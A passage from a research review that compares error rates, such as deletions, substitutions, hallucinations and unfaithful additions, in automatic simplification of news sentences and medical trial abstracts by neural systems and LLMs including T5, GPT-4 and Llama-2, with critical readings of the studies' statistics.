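| ControlTS | Wikilarge | 39.1 / 11.3 | 7.8 / 1.7 | 15.1 / 1.7 | 2 |
| T5 | Wikilarge | 14.4 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 1.6 / 0.0 | 1 |
| T5 | Newsela | 43.7 / 26.9 | 9.6 / 7.0 | 5.9 / 0.0 | 2 |

These figures come from small samples. The four substitution percentages for Dress on Newsela are consistent with a sample of 138 sentences, 22 of them at level 2, and the other rows with samples of roughly 100 to 150. One sentence accounts for nearly a percentage point, so small differences between systems mean little.

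Devaraj and colleagues conclude that the systems probably learned deletion from their training data, because deletions are frequent in both the references and the outputs. They conclude that substitution is probably a bias of the models themselves, because substitutions are more frequent in the outputs than in the references.

### Deletion

All three systems with results for both corpora lost information more often on Newsela than on Wikilarge, as did the references. T5 deleted information in 17.6% of sentences on Wikilarge and 70.6% on Newsela. This is consistent with the systems having learned deletion from the references.

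The recurrent systems' deletions on Wikilarge are harder to explain. Dress lost the main idea in 26.2% of sentences and EditNTS in 20.8%, compared with 3.5% of the references. However, those references come from the test set, which is much cleaner than the training set. According to Dong and colleagues, the sources in Wikilarge's training pairs average 25.2 words and the simplified sentences 18.5, a cut of about 26%. The graded test references are only about 3% shorter than their sources, if one weights the mean length change at each deletion level by its share of pairs. Some of the systems' excess deletion could therefore come from the training data.

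The training data can't fully explain the deletions, because T5 was trained on the same Wikilarge corpus and deleted information slightly less often than the reference simplifications did. The corpus strongly affects how often a given system deletes information, but the rate also varies almost threefold between systems on the same corpus.

The systems also differed from human editors in what they deleted. Newsela's editors sometimes dropped the main clause and kept a subordinate clause. Devaraj and colleagues did not find this pattern in the recurrent systems, which usually kept the main clause and cut what depended on it. For example, Dress kept the part of a sentence saying that a scene matters to J. K. Rowling because it shows Harry's bravery, but cut the part saying that he shows selflessness and compassion by retrieving Cedric's corpse. T5 sometimes lost the main idea by deleting a single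 important word.

The worst deletions removed the subject of the sentence. One source sentence states that Mary Barra became CEO of General Motors in 2014, the first woman to head a major car company. The system simplified this to "Also, just one woman leads a major automobile company." The output omits Barra and General Motors, and it wrongly turns the first woman to head such a company into the only one.

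### Substitution

Dress's results on Newsela are the best evidence that the systems produce substitutions themselves. Of its output sentences, 15.9% had a level 2 substitution, compared with 0.8% of the reference sentences. On Wikilarge, 26.8% of Access's sentences altered information at either level, compared with 7.6% of the references.

T5 is an exception to the general claim. On Wikilarge it made substitutions in 1.6% of sentences, well below the rate in the references, partly because it mostly copied the source and so had few chances to alter a fact. Among sentences without a substitution, T5's output had a mean edit distance of 0.09 from the source (0 means identical), while the other four systems averaged between 0.20 and 0.27.

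On Newsela, T5 made substitutions in 5.9% of sentences, all of them at level 1, which is about as often as the references. Copying can't explain this low rate, because T5's edit distance there was 0.33, higher than that of Dress. The two systems learned from the same kind of news sentences and changed them to a similar extent, but Dress made substitutions in 22% of sentences, almost four times as often. This supports Devaraj and colleagues' view that substitutions come mainly from the system, and suggests that they are a weakness of particular designs and not of neural simplification in general. Annotators agreed poorly on this category, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain.

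Zhang and Lapata describe one cause of these errors in their account of Dress. A network that writes one word at a time sometimes picks a word because it sounds natural after the previous ones, even though it is a poor substitute for what the source says. They added a component that ties each new word more closely to the source, but it did not remove the problem.

Devaraj and colleagues give an example that looks like this failure, without naming the system that produced it. In the source, some people agreed with a federal court and "started marrying people in the morning", but in the simplified sentence they "started trying in morning". "Trying" is a common verb that often follows "started", but its meaning is unrelated to "marrying". Another source sentence says that Glinde received its town charter on the village's 750th anniversary, while the simplified sentence says that the anniversary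 "was renamed".

Access probably made so many substitutions because its design favoured replacing words. *Controllable Sentence Simplification* (2019), which introduced the system, found that the marker for word frequency improved its SARI score on Wikilarge more than any other marker, by about 2.8 points. But replacing a rare word with a common one can change the meaning. Because SARI doesn't detect such errors, Access could have the highest score of the five systems while also making the most substitutions.

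### Insertion and gibberish

T5 inserted information in 16.6% of its Newsela sentences, compared with 3.4% for EditNTS and none for Dress. Newsela's references insert information in about 31% of sentences, so T5 may have been better at imitating its training data. But Devaraj and colleagues also changed how T5 chose its words between the two datasets. On Wikilarge they used beam search, which keeps the six most probable partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete one. On Newsela they used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of likely next words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

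Suppose the network gives a phrase such as "experts said" a 10% chance of opening a sentence. Beam search would almost always choose a more probable opening, while sampling would produce the phrase about one time in ten. The rest of the sentence would then have to continue from it. The study changed the corpus and the sampling method together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Gibberish was mainly a problem for the recurrent systems. EditNTS learned grammar largely from simplification pairs, and it had less than a third as many for Newsela as for Wikilarge. Newsela's references also left out more of the source text, so the system had to join what remained after long deletions. Although Dong and colleagues had included a second network to discourage ungrammatical output, more than a quarter of the Newsela sentences were gibberish, compared with none of the Wikilarge sentences.

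Devaraj and colleagues note that all three Transformer systems wrote far less gibberish than the recurrent ones, even Access, which was not pretrained. However, on Wikilarge, the only corpus where Access was tested, the recurrent system EditNTS did slightly better. On Newsela, the only Transformer was T5, which was also pretrained, so either the architecture or the pretraining could explain its advantage.

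### GPT-4 on single sentences

Studies of large language models use other error categories, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those above. *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification* (Wu and Arase, 2024), the most detailed of these studies on news, compares GPT-4 with Control-T5, a version of T5 with control tokens like those of Access. GPT-4 received three worked examples and instructions written for each dataset, which emphasized deletion for Newsela. Three graduate students, all advanced learners of English, marked errors in the output for 300 source sentences from each of three datasets. They then discussed their labels until they agreed, over eight sessions of about three hours.

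The counts for the 300 Newsela sentences are below.

| Error | GPT-4 | Control-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder words than in the source | 32 | 0 |
| Harder sentence structure | 3 | 0 |
| Meaning altered by choice of words | 31 | 21 |
| Meaning altered by sentence structure | 2 | 2 |
| Key name replaced by a pronoun or vague phrase | 12 | 96 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 3 |
| Sentences with at least one error | 73 | 115 |

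GPT-4 produced fewer faulty sentences than Control-T5, but only because Control-T5 replaced names with words such as "he". GPT-4 altered the meaning or added unsupported content 39 times, compared with 26 times for Control-T5. Control-T5 probably made fewer of these errors because it deleted so much text that less remained to get wrong.

The error categories cover missing names but no other missing information. To fill that gap, raters in a second task scored all 1,077 Newsela test sentences for meaning preservation from 1 to 3, and were told to avoid the middle score unless a case was really difficult. GPT-4 averaged 2.66, Control-T5 1.16 and the human references 1.67. If the raters had used only 1 and 3, these averages would mean that about 83% of GPT-4's sentences preserved the meaning, compared with 8% of Control-T5's and a third of the references. GPT-4 kept far more of the meaning than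 Newsela's editors did, although its instructions encouraged deletion.

Wu and Arase illustrate the difference with a sentence in which Obama says that children still fail to meet their full potential, even without mobs armed with bricks and bottles to keep young black women out of higher education. Control-T5 kept only the second half, as a sentence fragment. GPT-4 wrote that children fall short of their potential even when "no threats" stand between them and a better education. GPT-4's version deserves its higher rating because it keeps Obama's main point. But it omits the mobs and the young black women, and so loses the comparison with the era of segregation. The scheme of Devaraj and colleagues would count this as a deletion.

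GPT-4's advantage was clearer on Wikipedia sentences, where 109 of its 600 outputs had an error, compared with 214 for Control-T5. The annotators found 4 hallucinations in GPT-4's output and 40 in Control-T5's. When simplifying a sentence saying that Orton and his wife "welcomed" a daughter, Control-T5 wrote that Orton gave birth to his wife, while GPT-4 wrote that the couple had a baby girl.

In *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023) graded individual edits instead of whole sentences. Their annotation scheme, SALSA, has 21 types of edit, some successful and some faulty. Six trained undergraduates used it to make about 19,000 annotations on 840 simplifications by eleven language models and two human writers. The source sentences came from Wikipedia, but many report recent events because the researchers chose articles from late 2022 and early 2023 that the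 models had not seen in training.

Across all models, 16% of the edits were errors. The rate was 9% for GPT-3.5 with a few worked examples in its prompt and 6% for the human writers. Because a long sentence takes many edits, most simplified texts can contain an error even when the rate per edit is low. For GPT-3.5 and an earlier trained system called MUSS, 63% of the simplifications contained at least one error. These errors include clumsy wording and needless changes, so the share with a factual error must be lower.

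Harmful deletions accounted for 35% of the human writers' errors but 8% of GPT-3.5's errors when it was given examples. GPT-3.5 added content 17% more often than the humans did. As in the study by Devaraj and colleagues, annotators agreed well on deletions (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75) and much less on insertions (0.45). For substitutions that add information, alpha was 0.15.

Some of the remaining errors change only a few words but substantially alter the meaning. One source sentence says that grocery inflation in the United Kingdom had reached a record 17.1%. GPT-4 wrote that the cost of groceries "has increased to a record 17.1%". It replaced the technical word "inflation" with the more familiar "cost", but 17.1% is the rate at which prices were rising, not the cost itself. Smaller open models made cruder errors. Another source sentence said that an Indian tax provision was meant to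 capture some of the money that foreign investors were putting into start-ups. One of these models wrote that the provision was "aimed at stopping foreign investors", which wrongly describes a tax on investment as a ban.

### Testing readers on simplified news

A factual error matters less if readers can still work out the right answer from the rest of the passage. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, therefore tested what people understood. They took the first two paragraphs of 30 articles that an English-teaching website had adapted from *The Guardian*. Each of the 60 passages had three multiple-choice questions and a simplified version by a human writer. Nine automatic systems produced further versions. One of 112 native English speakers answered each question for each version, giving 1,980 answers.

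Each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones. The most plausible wrong answer reflected a misreading of the relevant words. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option to catch deletions, which stated that the passage did not support the question or any of its answers.

The table below shows the results for the original, the human version and the four best systems. The last column is the share of answers that were neither correct nor incorrect.

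| Version | Correct (%) | "Not supported" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3 | 12.2 |
| Human simplification | 77.2 | 14.4 |
| MUSS, trained on Wikilarge | 76.1 | 13.9 |
| Control-T5, trained on Wikilarge | 74.4 | 15.0 |
| ChatGPT | 74.4 | 15.0 |
| MUSS, trained without simplification pairs | 73.3 | 16.1 |

Four other results from systems that write for a chosen school grade were between 68% and 71%. The weakest system, Keep it Simple, cut the passages to about half their length, and its readers answered 20.5% of the questions correctly.

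Agrawal and Carpuat conclude that even the best system does not fully preserve meaning, because its readers marked at least 14% of questions as unanswerable. Their controls weaken this conclusion. Readers of the original text marked 12% as unanswerable, only three fewer of the 180 questions, and readers of the human simplification marked slightly more than readers of the best system did. The original and ChatGPT versions differed by seven correct answers, a gap that chance could produce when different people read the two versions.

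The systems did worse when Agrawal and Carpuat counted only questions that readers could answer from both human-written versions. Between 8% and 47% of these questions became unanswerable, depending on the system. Even the 8% may partly reflect differences between readers, since two people who answered the same questions agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.437, which is read like Krippendorff's alpha). Agrawal and Carpuat suspected that deletion was the cause, so they checked how many words of the question and answers appeared in the passage. This measure flagged about 60% of the unanswerable cases but also 35% of the others, which is only modest support for their suspicion.

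A system can score well on comprehension without making the text easier. ChatGPT's versions had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.5, the same as the originals, while the human versions averaged 7.4. ChatGPT may have preserved the meaning partly because it simplified so little. The comprehension questions also covered only some of the facts in each passage, and fluent native speakers can often fill in gaps that a language learner or a child could not.

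The best evidence that LLM simplification can improve understanding comes from subjects other than news. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, a randomized study by Google researchers, 4,563 people read original or simplified texts on subjects such as law, finance and biology. Readers of the simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly. The original texts were specialist writing, which leaves more room for improvement than a newspaper article does for a native speaker.

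### Whole articles, other languages and publishers

There is little evidence on how current LLMs simplify complete news articles. Published error counts for simplified news seem to cover only single sentences and no model newer than GPT-4, from 2023. Whole articles have mostly been evaluated through preference ratings. Qiang and colleagues showed people 100 Newsela documents and asked whether GPT-4o or the human editor had simplified each one better. GPT-4o won 65.7% of the comparisons on simplicity, 59.3% on coherence and 52.3% on faithfulness. Newsela's editors often left out a great deal, so roughly matching them on faithfulness is a modest achievement.

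LLMs may also delete more when they receive a whole article. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), in its review of earlier research, reports that prompted LLMs outperform older systems on documents, but that simple prompts often lead to lost information and heavy deletion. On news sentences, however, Wu and Arase found that GPT-4 kept more than the human editors did. Both findings can be true if the model has little to cut from one sentence but can drop entire sentences from an article.

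The prompt can make factual errors worse. *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification* (2026) gives three prompts for rewriting news articles for elementary-level readers. One tells the model to remove or shorten secondary details, then verify that "all original facts and main ideas are preserved". No model can do both, because secondary details are facts too. Another forbids adding, removing or changing facts. That instruction is consistent, but it rules out most of what Newsela's editors did.

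Research on languages other than English has concentrated on building datasets and prompts, but *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of LLMs that simplify between English and French, does count errors. Added information was the most common error, with 14 cases when the model translated and simplified in a single step and 10 when it simplified first. However, the study's example is medical, and it identifies additions by comparing the output with a human simplification, so a detail counted as added could be in the source.

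Two studies of Estonian text simplification show how hard it is to judge all content changes by one standard. The prompts in *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) ask the model to delete sentences and add explanations, so a grader who counted all such changes as errors would penalize the model for following instructions. *Improving Estonian Text Simplification through Pretrained Language Models and Custom Datasets* (2025) notes that LLMs often can't reach the lowest reading levels without losing meaning.

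*Lexical Simplification Benchmarks for English, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2022) lists easy-language news services in Spain, Denmark and Japan. The Japanese service, from the broadcaster NHK, employs language instructors to rewrite the articles, according to *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023). No error rates appear to be available for automatically simplified news that publishers have released.

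LLM output is now also used as training data. The Estonian dataset from the 2025 study combines translated pairs with pairs that GPT-4 generated, some of which people checked by hand. Any insertion or altered fact that the checkers missed becomes part of a reference simplification that later systems learn from.

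## Errors made by language models on medical text

Devaraj and colleagues also applied their severity levels to medical text, but only to ten randomly chosen outputs of one system. That system came from *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, which fine-tuned BART, a pretrained Transformer, on matching paragraphs from Cochrane's abstracts and plain language summaries. Because the source paragraphs are hard to understand, they did not use crowd workers this time. A co-author, a final-year linguistics student, compared each output with its source.

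### Ten Cochrane paragraphs

The student graded the ten paragraphs as follows.

| Severity | Paragraphs by deletion grade | By insertion grade | By substitution grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or trivial (0) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Main idea kept (1) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Main idea lost (2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All ten simplified paragraphs had lost nontrivial information, and three had at least one level 2 error. Devaraj and colleagues call the error rate "disconcerting", but ten paragraphs are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for three out of ten runs from about 7% to 65%. One person with no medical training graded the paragraphs, and nobody graded them a second time. A paragraph also has more chances to lose information than a sentence, so the result isn't directly comparable with the sentence-level rates for news.

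One source paragraph described a review of two trials in which 1,300 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) received injections of "recombinant human ciliary neurotrophic factor" or a placebo. The model's simplified sentence kept the number of patients and the jargon, including the drug's name and the word "subcutaneous", but left out the disease, one of the few details a patient would look for.

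In another paragraph, the source described studies with "methodological limitations". The simplified text called them "of poor quality" and then mentioned the limitations too. Devaraj and colleagues count "of poor quality" as an insertion. Good studies also have limitations, so the source doesn't support the harsher judgement.

### "No difference" and "not enough evidence"

In one of the ten cases, the source reads, "There was no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates." In the simplified text, this became "not enough evidence to determine if there was an important difference".

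These are different claims. The first is that the operations turned out the same, and the second is that the studies can't settle whether they did. Suppose that 5 of 50 patients have complications after each operation. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is the complication rate and *n* the number of patients in each group. This comes to about 12 percentage points in either direction, so one operation could be much riskier than the other and a study of this size could easily miss it. If 500 of 5,000 patients have complications in each group, the interval shrinks to 1.2 points in either direction, and any difference that remains is probably too small to matter. "Not enough evidence" describes the small study, and "no important difference" describes the large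 one.

Medical abstracts often use "no difference" to mean only that the difference was not statistically significant. The model's version could therefore describe the underlying review more accurately than the abstract did. But the source sentence gives no confidence interval or number of patients, so the model had no grounds for the change. The model probably reproduced a phrase common in Cochrane summaries, whose writers work from the full review and can see how strong the evidence is.

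Devaraj and colleagues list this change as a level 2 insertion in the body of their paper but use it to illustrate substitution in the appendix. The appendix's classification fits their counts better. They found a level 2 insertion in only one of the ten paragraphs, and they already list "of poor quality" as one, so both changes could be level 2 insertions only if they came from the same paragraph.

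Either label is defensible. An annotator who treats the finding as one piece of information will see a substitution, because one finding replaces another. An annotator who breaks the sentence into parts will see an insertion (the new claim about the strength of the evidence) and a deletion (the missing result). The choice depends on how large a piece of text counts as one item, which the scheme doesn't specify. The counts suggest that the categories overlapped elsewhere too. All ten paragraphs had a deletion and five had more than one error, so those five should be the ones with an insertion, and both paragraphs with a substitution must be among them. For medical text, separate rates of insertion and substitution are therefore less informative than the combined rate of unsupported statements.

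### Rating LLM summaries of trials

Much more evidence exists for LLMs. *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses 115 abstracts of randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which compare treatments by assigning participants to them at random. It excludes abstracts that had a human-written plain language summary in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, because the models might have seen that summary in training. GPT-4 and two smaller open models, Llama-2-Chat and Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters each, summarized every abstract in plain language, producing 345 summaries. The prompts contained no worked examples, since a patient using a chatbot would be unlikely to supply any.

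Two fifth-year medical students rated how well each summary described four elements of the trial, known together as PICO: the population (who took part), the intervention (the treatment under test), the comparator (what the researchers compared it with, such as a placebo) and the outcome (what they measured). A rating of 4 means the summary describes the element accurately, 3 means the description is vague or somewhat inaccurate, 2 means it is severely inaccurate or lacks a critical detail, and 1 means the element is missing. The students used a similar scale for the trial's results, checking each summary against result statements that earlier annotators had marked in the abstracts. They also wrote a short reason for each rating.

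| Model | Population | Intervention | Comparator | Outcome | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.30 | 3.70 | 3.42 | 3.77 | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| GPT-4 | 3.12 | 3.52 | 3.20 | 3.56 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2 | 2.71 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 3.00 |

An average on this scale gives only a range for the share of faulty summaries, because a faulty rating can be one to three points below full marks. GPT-4's descriptions of the comparator averaged 0.80 points below full marks, so between 27% and 80% of them were inaccurate, vague or missing. For the intervention, the same calculation gives between 16% and 48%.

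All three models described the treatment and the outcome better than the participants and the comparator. One of the abstracts reported a trial that compared general advice on healthy eating with several levels of personalized advice, one of which included a test for a gene linked to heart health and the need for the vitamin folate. GPT-4 wrote that people in the trial learned whether they had the risk gene and that knowing this did not make them eat more healthily, but it left out the group that received general advice. Joseph and colleagues point out that readers can't understand a finding of "no difference" without knowing which groups were compared.

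The two students' agreement on the PICO elements was low for the first 30 summaries that both rated, so the researchers rewrote the instructions and had the students discuss their disagreements. On 15 further summaries, rated without discussion, kappa ranged from 0.56 for the population to 0.80 for the intervention. For the results it was 0.47. This version of kappa assumes that two raters would agree by chance a quarter of the time on a four-point scale, so 0.47 means that the students chose the same rating in about 60% of cases. They double-rated only 75 of the 345 summaries, so the other 270 depend on one person's judgement.

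### Additions and contradictions

The students also highlighted any information that a summary added to the abstract and judged whether it was factual. A correct definition of whiplash, for instance, counted as factual. Their judgments agreed well, with a kappa of 0.86 for the 48 additions that both had noticed. The table below gives the results and two measures of how much each model simplified the text: Flesch-Kincaid grade level and overlap, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording the summary shares with the abstract.

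| Model | Non-factual additions | Summaries with at least one | Summaries with a contradiction | Change in reading level | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 0.6 grades harder | 0.479 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% | 10.4% | 2.9 grades easier | 0.146 |
| Llama-2 | 57 | 38.3% | 25.2% | 2.9 grades easier | 0.136 |

Joseph and colleagues found that 36 of 115 GPT-4 summaries, or 31.3%, contained at least one non-factual (false or misleading) addition. Their table reports the figure this way, but their running text gives 31.3% as a share of all additions. The table is right, because 53 additions can't be 31.3% of any whole number, since 53 of 169 is 31.4% and 53 of 170 is 31.2%.

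Some of these additions presented a research question as a finding. One abstract described a study of whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, but Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". Other additions were more bad advice than false statements. GPT-4 ended its summary of a knee arthritis trial by suggesting that a morphine injection could help "granny or grandpa". The student who marked this as non-factual conceded that the information was technically true. The childish phrasing probably came from the prompt, which asked for text a fifth grader could understand.

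The contradiction rates are less reliable because the students agreed poorly on what counted as a contradiction. Some cases were clear reversals. In a comparison of kidney operations, patients needed an average of 107 mg of a painkiller with keyhole surgery and 682 mg with open surgery, but Llama-2 wrote that keyhole surgery "needs more medicine". Others were debatable, as when an abstract called the same keyhole operation "an emerging standard of care" and GPT-4 wrote that it was "becoming the best choice". One student marked this as an exaggeration, but someone else might accept it as ordinary simplification.

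### Accuracy and simplicity

Joseph and colleagues conclude that simplicity and factual accuracy trade off against each other. Alpaca had the best ratings on every element, but it mostly deleted parts of the abstract and copied the rest. Its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased much more and made more errors.

The study can't establish how much of this is a trade-off, because the models received different instructions. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 for a version that a fifth grader could understand, but asked Alpaca to make the text easier for non-native English speakers. Alpaca also always chose the most probable next word, while the other two models drew words at random according to their probabilities. Either difference could have made Alpaca more cautious.

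GPT-4 and Llama-2 make a fairer comparison because they simplified the abstracts to almost the same reading level and reused about equally little of their wording. GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.33 for accuracy and Llama-2's averaged 3.00. Llama-2's summaries were also shorter, averaging 116 tokens (words or parts of words) against 163 for GPT-4 and 344 for the abstracts. At a given level of simplicity, then, accuracy still depends a good deal on the model and perhaps on how much the summary leaves out.

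### GPT-3 on trial abstracts

Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), three of whom later co-wrote FactPICO, were less critical of an older model in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*. They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in November 2022, on 100 RCT abstracts published after the release, so that the model could not have seen them in training. The model wrote a technical summary and a plain one for each abstract. The prompt for the plain summary was later used with Llama-2 in FactPICO.

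Three people with medical training, hired through a freelancing site, rated all the summaries. They found most summaries coherent and useful, and most of the mistakes minor. Omissions were more common than errors. The plain summaries had fewer omissions than the technical ones but slightly more errors.

When a rater marked a PICO element as underspecified, the survey asked for the reason. Raters gave only 13 such reasons for the 100 plain summaries. Three summaries left out some of the outcomes, two lacked the comparator, and two lacked key details about the patients, such as their condition. One omitted the population and one the intervention. The technical summaries did worse, largely because 41 omitted the number of participants, but the survey did not offer that option for plain summaries. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about the plain versions were simpler, which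 may explain part of the lower omission count.

Shaib and colleagues also found that in more than 70% of the model's summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched sentences in the source. This copying makes a summary more faithful, and they suggest that it also explains why omissions outnumbered errors.

The model did much worse when it had to combine several trials. The researchers took 50 Cochrane reviews, had the model summarize the trials in each one and then asked it what the evidence showed. Three other medically trained raters found that most of the model's conclusions followed from the summaries, but more than half of its conclusions disagreed with those of the human reviewers. The model reported a benefit in most cases, while the reviewers were more cautious. This part of the study did not involve plain language, but a patient who pastes several abstracts into a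 chatbot and asks whether a treatment works gives it a similar task.

### Comparison with human writers

None of these three medical studies included ratings of human-written plain summaries alongside the models' output. The PLABA contest did in 2023, in the blind ratings described earlier. The table gives some of the scores out of 100 from the second round of ratings. Accuracy is the average of completeness and faithfulness.

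| Version | Completeness | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 98.7 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Llama 13B, fine-tuned | 95.3 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 93.2 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Human adaptations, average of four sets | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 93.6 |

The best system used text-davinci-003, the model that Shaib and colleagues had tested. It was more accurate than three of the four sets of human adaptations but less accurate than the best set, which scored 99.2. Its advantage came mostly from completeness. In faithfulness it led the human average by 0.3 points, or less than half a sentence in a sample of about 120.

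In Ondov and colleagues' first round, different people rated the same text-davinci-003 output and scored it 94.9 for accuracy. The change of raters moved the score by 2.8 points, twice the model's lead over the human average. These results support the conclusion that the best models of 2023 roughly matched expert writers on this task, but not that they beat them.

In 2024 the raters judged every sentence of 400 abstracts from 19 systems, without human adaptations for comparison. Accuracy ranged from 74.4 for a version of Llama 3.1 to 97.7 for a BART model, which scored only 48.8 for simplicity. The system with the best overall score used GPT-4o and scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity, but only 81.2 for completeness. A system built on the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 94.5 for accuracy and 89.1 for simplicity, so a system could be both accurate and easy to read. Across individual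 abstracts, Ondov and colleagues found that accuracy was closely related to completeness but not much to simplicity.

High scores did not rule out large fabrications. The organizers prompted text-davinci-003 one sentence at a time, each time showing it the earlier sentences paired with their simplified versions. Ondov and colleagues describe its output for an abstract on neck and shoulder pain in Japanese women who had recently given birth. The model simplified the second sentence correctly, then continued the pattern by inventing another source sentence and simplifying that too. In its invented results, 61.4% of the women had pain, and the causes included age and work. Nine sentences later, the model correctly gave the real factors, which were the women's mental state, breastfeeding, a history of premenstrual syndrome and anaemia in pregnancy, so the simplified abstract contained two incompatible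 lists of causes.

The accuracy ratings could easily have missed this fabrication. The 2023 raters checked accuracy in three sentences per abstract, chosen by the organizers for their relevance to a consumer's question. The fabrication was attached to a sentence about how many women took part, a kind of sentence that would seldom be chosen. The organizers did not search all the outputs for fabrications, so nobody knows how common they were.

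Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters, added unsupported details throughout its simplification of an abstract on surgery for detached retinas. It repeatedly referred to 100 eyes and described check-ups at three months and one year, none of which the abstract mentions.

### Why the verdicts differ

Taken alone, the PLABA results suggest that LLMs had largely solved the problem by 2023, while the FactPICO results suggest that nearly a third of GPT-4's summaries were misleading. Progress in the models can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 is newer than text-davinci-003 but was rated worse.

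Part of the gap is arithmetic. PLABA's scores describe sentences, and FactPICO's 31.3% describes whole summaries. If 3.4% of a model's sentences are unfaithful, as text-davinci-003's score implies, and the errors are independent, then the chance that a ten-sentence abstract contains at least one is

1 − 0.966¹⁰ ≈ 29%.

The chance could be higher, because PLABA gave half marks to sentences that were only partly unfaithful. If all the faults were of that kind, 6.8% of sentences and 51% of ten-sentence abstracts would contain one. The same calculation for the human writers gives 32% to 54%. These percentages don't measure the same thing as FactPICO's non-factual additions, but they show that a model can be faithful in nearly every sentence and still leave an error in a large share of documents.

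The task also matters, and BART is the clearest example. BART fine-tuned on Cochrane paragraphs lost information in all ten paragraphs that Devaraj and colleagues checked. The University of Amsterdam's BART model, which ranked first for accuracy in the 2024 contest, was also trained on Cochrane summaries but rephrased one sentence at a time. It had the highest completeness score of any system (94.7), though its very low simplicity score suggests that it changed little. PLABA's rules encouraged small changes because systems had to account for each source sentence, whereas the models in FactPICO cut the abstracts by half or more.

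Raters also find more faults of a particular kind when they are asked about it directly. In Shaib and colleagues' study, raters could give a missing comparator as a reason for calling the intervention underspecified, and they did so for two summaries in 100. FactPICO has a separate rating for the comparator, and at least 27% of GPT-4's summaries fell short on it. Different models wrote the two sets of summaries, but the gap is so large that the difference in questions probably explains part of it. PLABA's raters had no checklist of trial elements. They judged whether the points in a sentence matched the source, so a sentence that described the treatment correctly would not lose marks because the comparator was hard to find elsewhere.

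PLABA and FactPICO also judged added material differently. PLABA's 2023 raters judged faithfulness against the abstract alone and scored explanations separately. In FactPICO, an addition counted as non-factual if either student objected to it, even if the objection was that it was poor advice. PLABA's scores are the better guide to whether a model can translate an abstract sentence by sentence, while FactPICO's better reflect what patients get when they ask a chatbot to explain a trial. FactPICO doesn't show how often human writers would make the same mistakes if they had to write for ten-year-olds in half the space.

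### Ratings of newer models

Published ratings of more recent models are smaller in scale. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released between 2024 and 2026. Each model summarized 200 records of completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 146 of them on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. It wrote separate summaries of each record for healthcare providers, for patients, and for insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. Williams prompted the models to write 150 to 200 words, use only information from the record and acknowledge missing data.

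One annotator compared 51 of the 1,800 summaries with their records and scored them from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six scales. The average for unsupported claims was 1.55, by far the lowest, which means that between 23 and 37 of the summaries scored 1. Factual accuracy, which covers numerical results, averaged 2.29, so at least 18 summaries had a number that was imprecise or wrong. Selective reporting (2.71) and the handling of statistical claims (2.73) scored higher. The three models had similar patterns of scores, and scores for unsupported claims were slightly lower in the summaries for patients.

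These figures look worse than FactPICO's, even though the models are newer and the prompts forbade additions. However, Williams counted any claim that the annotator could not trace to the record. A correct explanation of how a drug works would count as a violation here and as a factual addition in FactPICO. The models also had less source text, because each record had only seven fields, such as the title, the number of participants and the outcome results, around which they had to write connected prose. Only one annotator checked the output, so it is unknown how far another reader would have agreed. The scores are good evidence that a prompt forbidding outside information doesn't keep it out, but weak evidence of how often patients would be misled.

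*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found almost the opposite when it tested models on questions about research papers on microbes that cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made 2 and GPT-5 Nano made 7. With a sample of this size, the true rate for the larger models could still be as high as about 4%. Answering a question about a paper is also easier to do faithfully than rewriting it for a lay reader, because the model doesn't have to find simpler words. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out something the experts had mentioned in 68 of its answers and GPT-5 did so in 67, slightly more often than the smaller models.

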